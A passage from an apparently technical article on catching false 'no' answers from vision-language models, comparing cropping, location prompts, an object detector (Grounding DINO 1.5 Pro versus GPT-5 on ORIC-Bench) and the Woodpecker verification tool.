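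When the model says a feature is absent, the user may not know where to crop. A program could ask about the whole picture and each of its quarters, which takes five runs, and accept a yes to any of the five questions. But if each question had an independent 5% chance of a false yes, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Because searching through crops makes false yeses more likely, it needs the same comparison at equal yes ratios.

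Asking the model for a location first would show where to crop. The effect on its yes or no is harder to predict, because the location it writes influences the answer that follows. "Where is the spoon?" assumes that there is a spoon, and a model that invents a location may then say that the spoon is there. If the prompt allows "nowhere", a model that writes it will probably then say there is no spoon. It is safer to use the location only to choose a crop, and to ask about that crop in a new conversation.

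An object detector can also suggest where to look, but it is poor at deciding the final answer. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro found more of the present objects on ORIC-Bench than GPT-5 did, but only because its criterion for "yes" was looser. Its $d'$ was about 1.5, slightly below GPT-5's 1.7.

The detector could instead prompt a second look whenever it reports an object that the VLM has denied. On 1,000 questions about present objects and 1,000 about absent ones, GPT-5 would give 291 false denials and 866 correct no answers at its ORIC-Bench error rates. If the detector also kept its ORIC-Bench error rates, and its errors were independent of GPT-5's, it would flag about 267 of the false denials and 390 of the correct no answers. About a third of all questions would then need a second look, and two in five of those would involve a false denial. The detector would probably flag fewer false denials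 in practice, because small or blurred objects are hard for both systems.

Shin mentions Woodpecker, an automatic tool that uses specialised models to verify the claims in a finished reply. To catch a false denial such as "there is no spoon", a tool like this must check statements that something is absent as well as statements that something is present.
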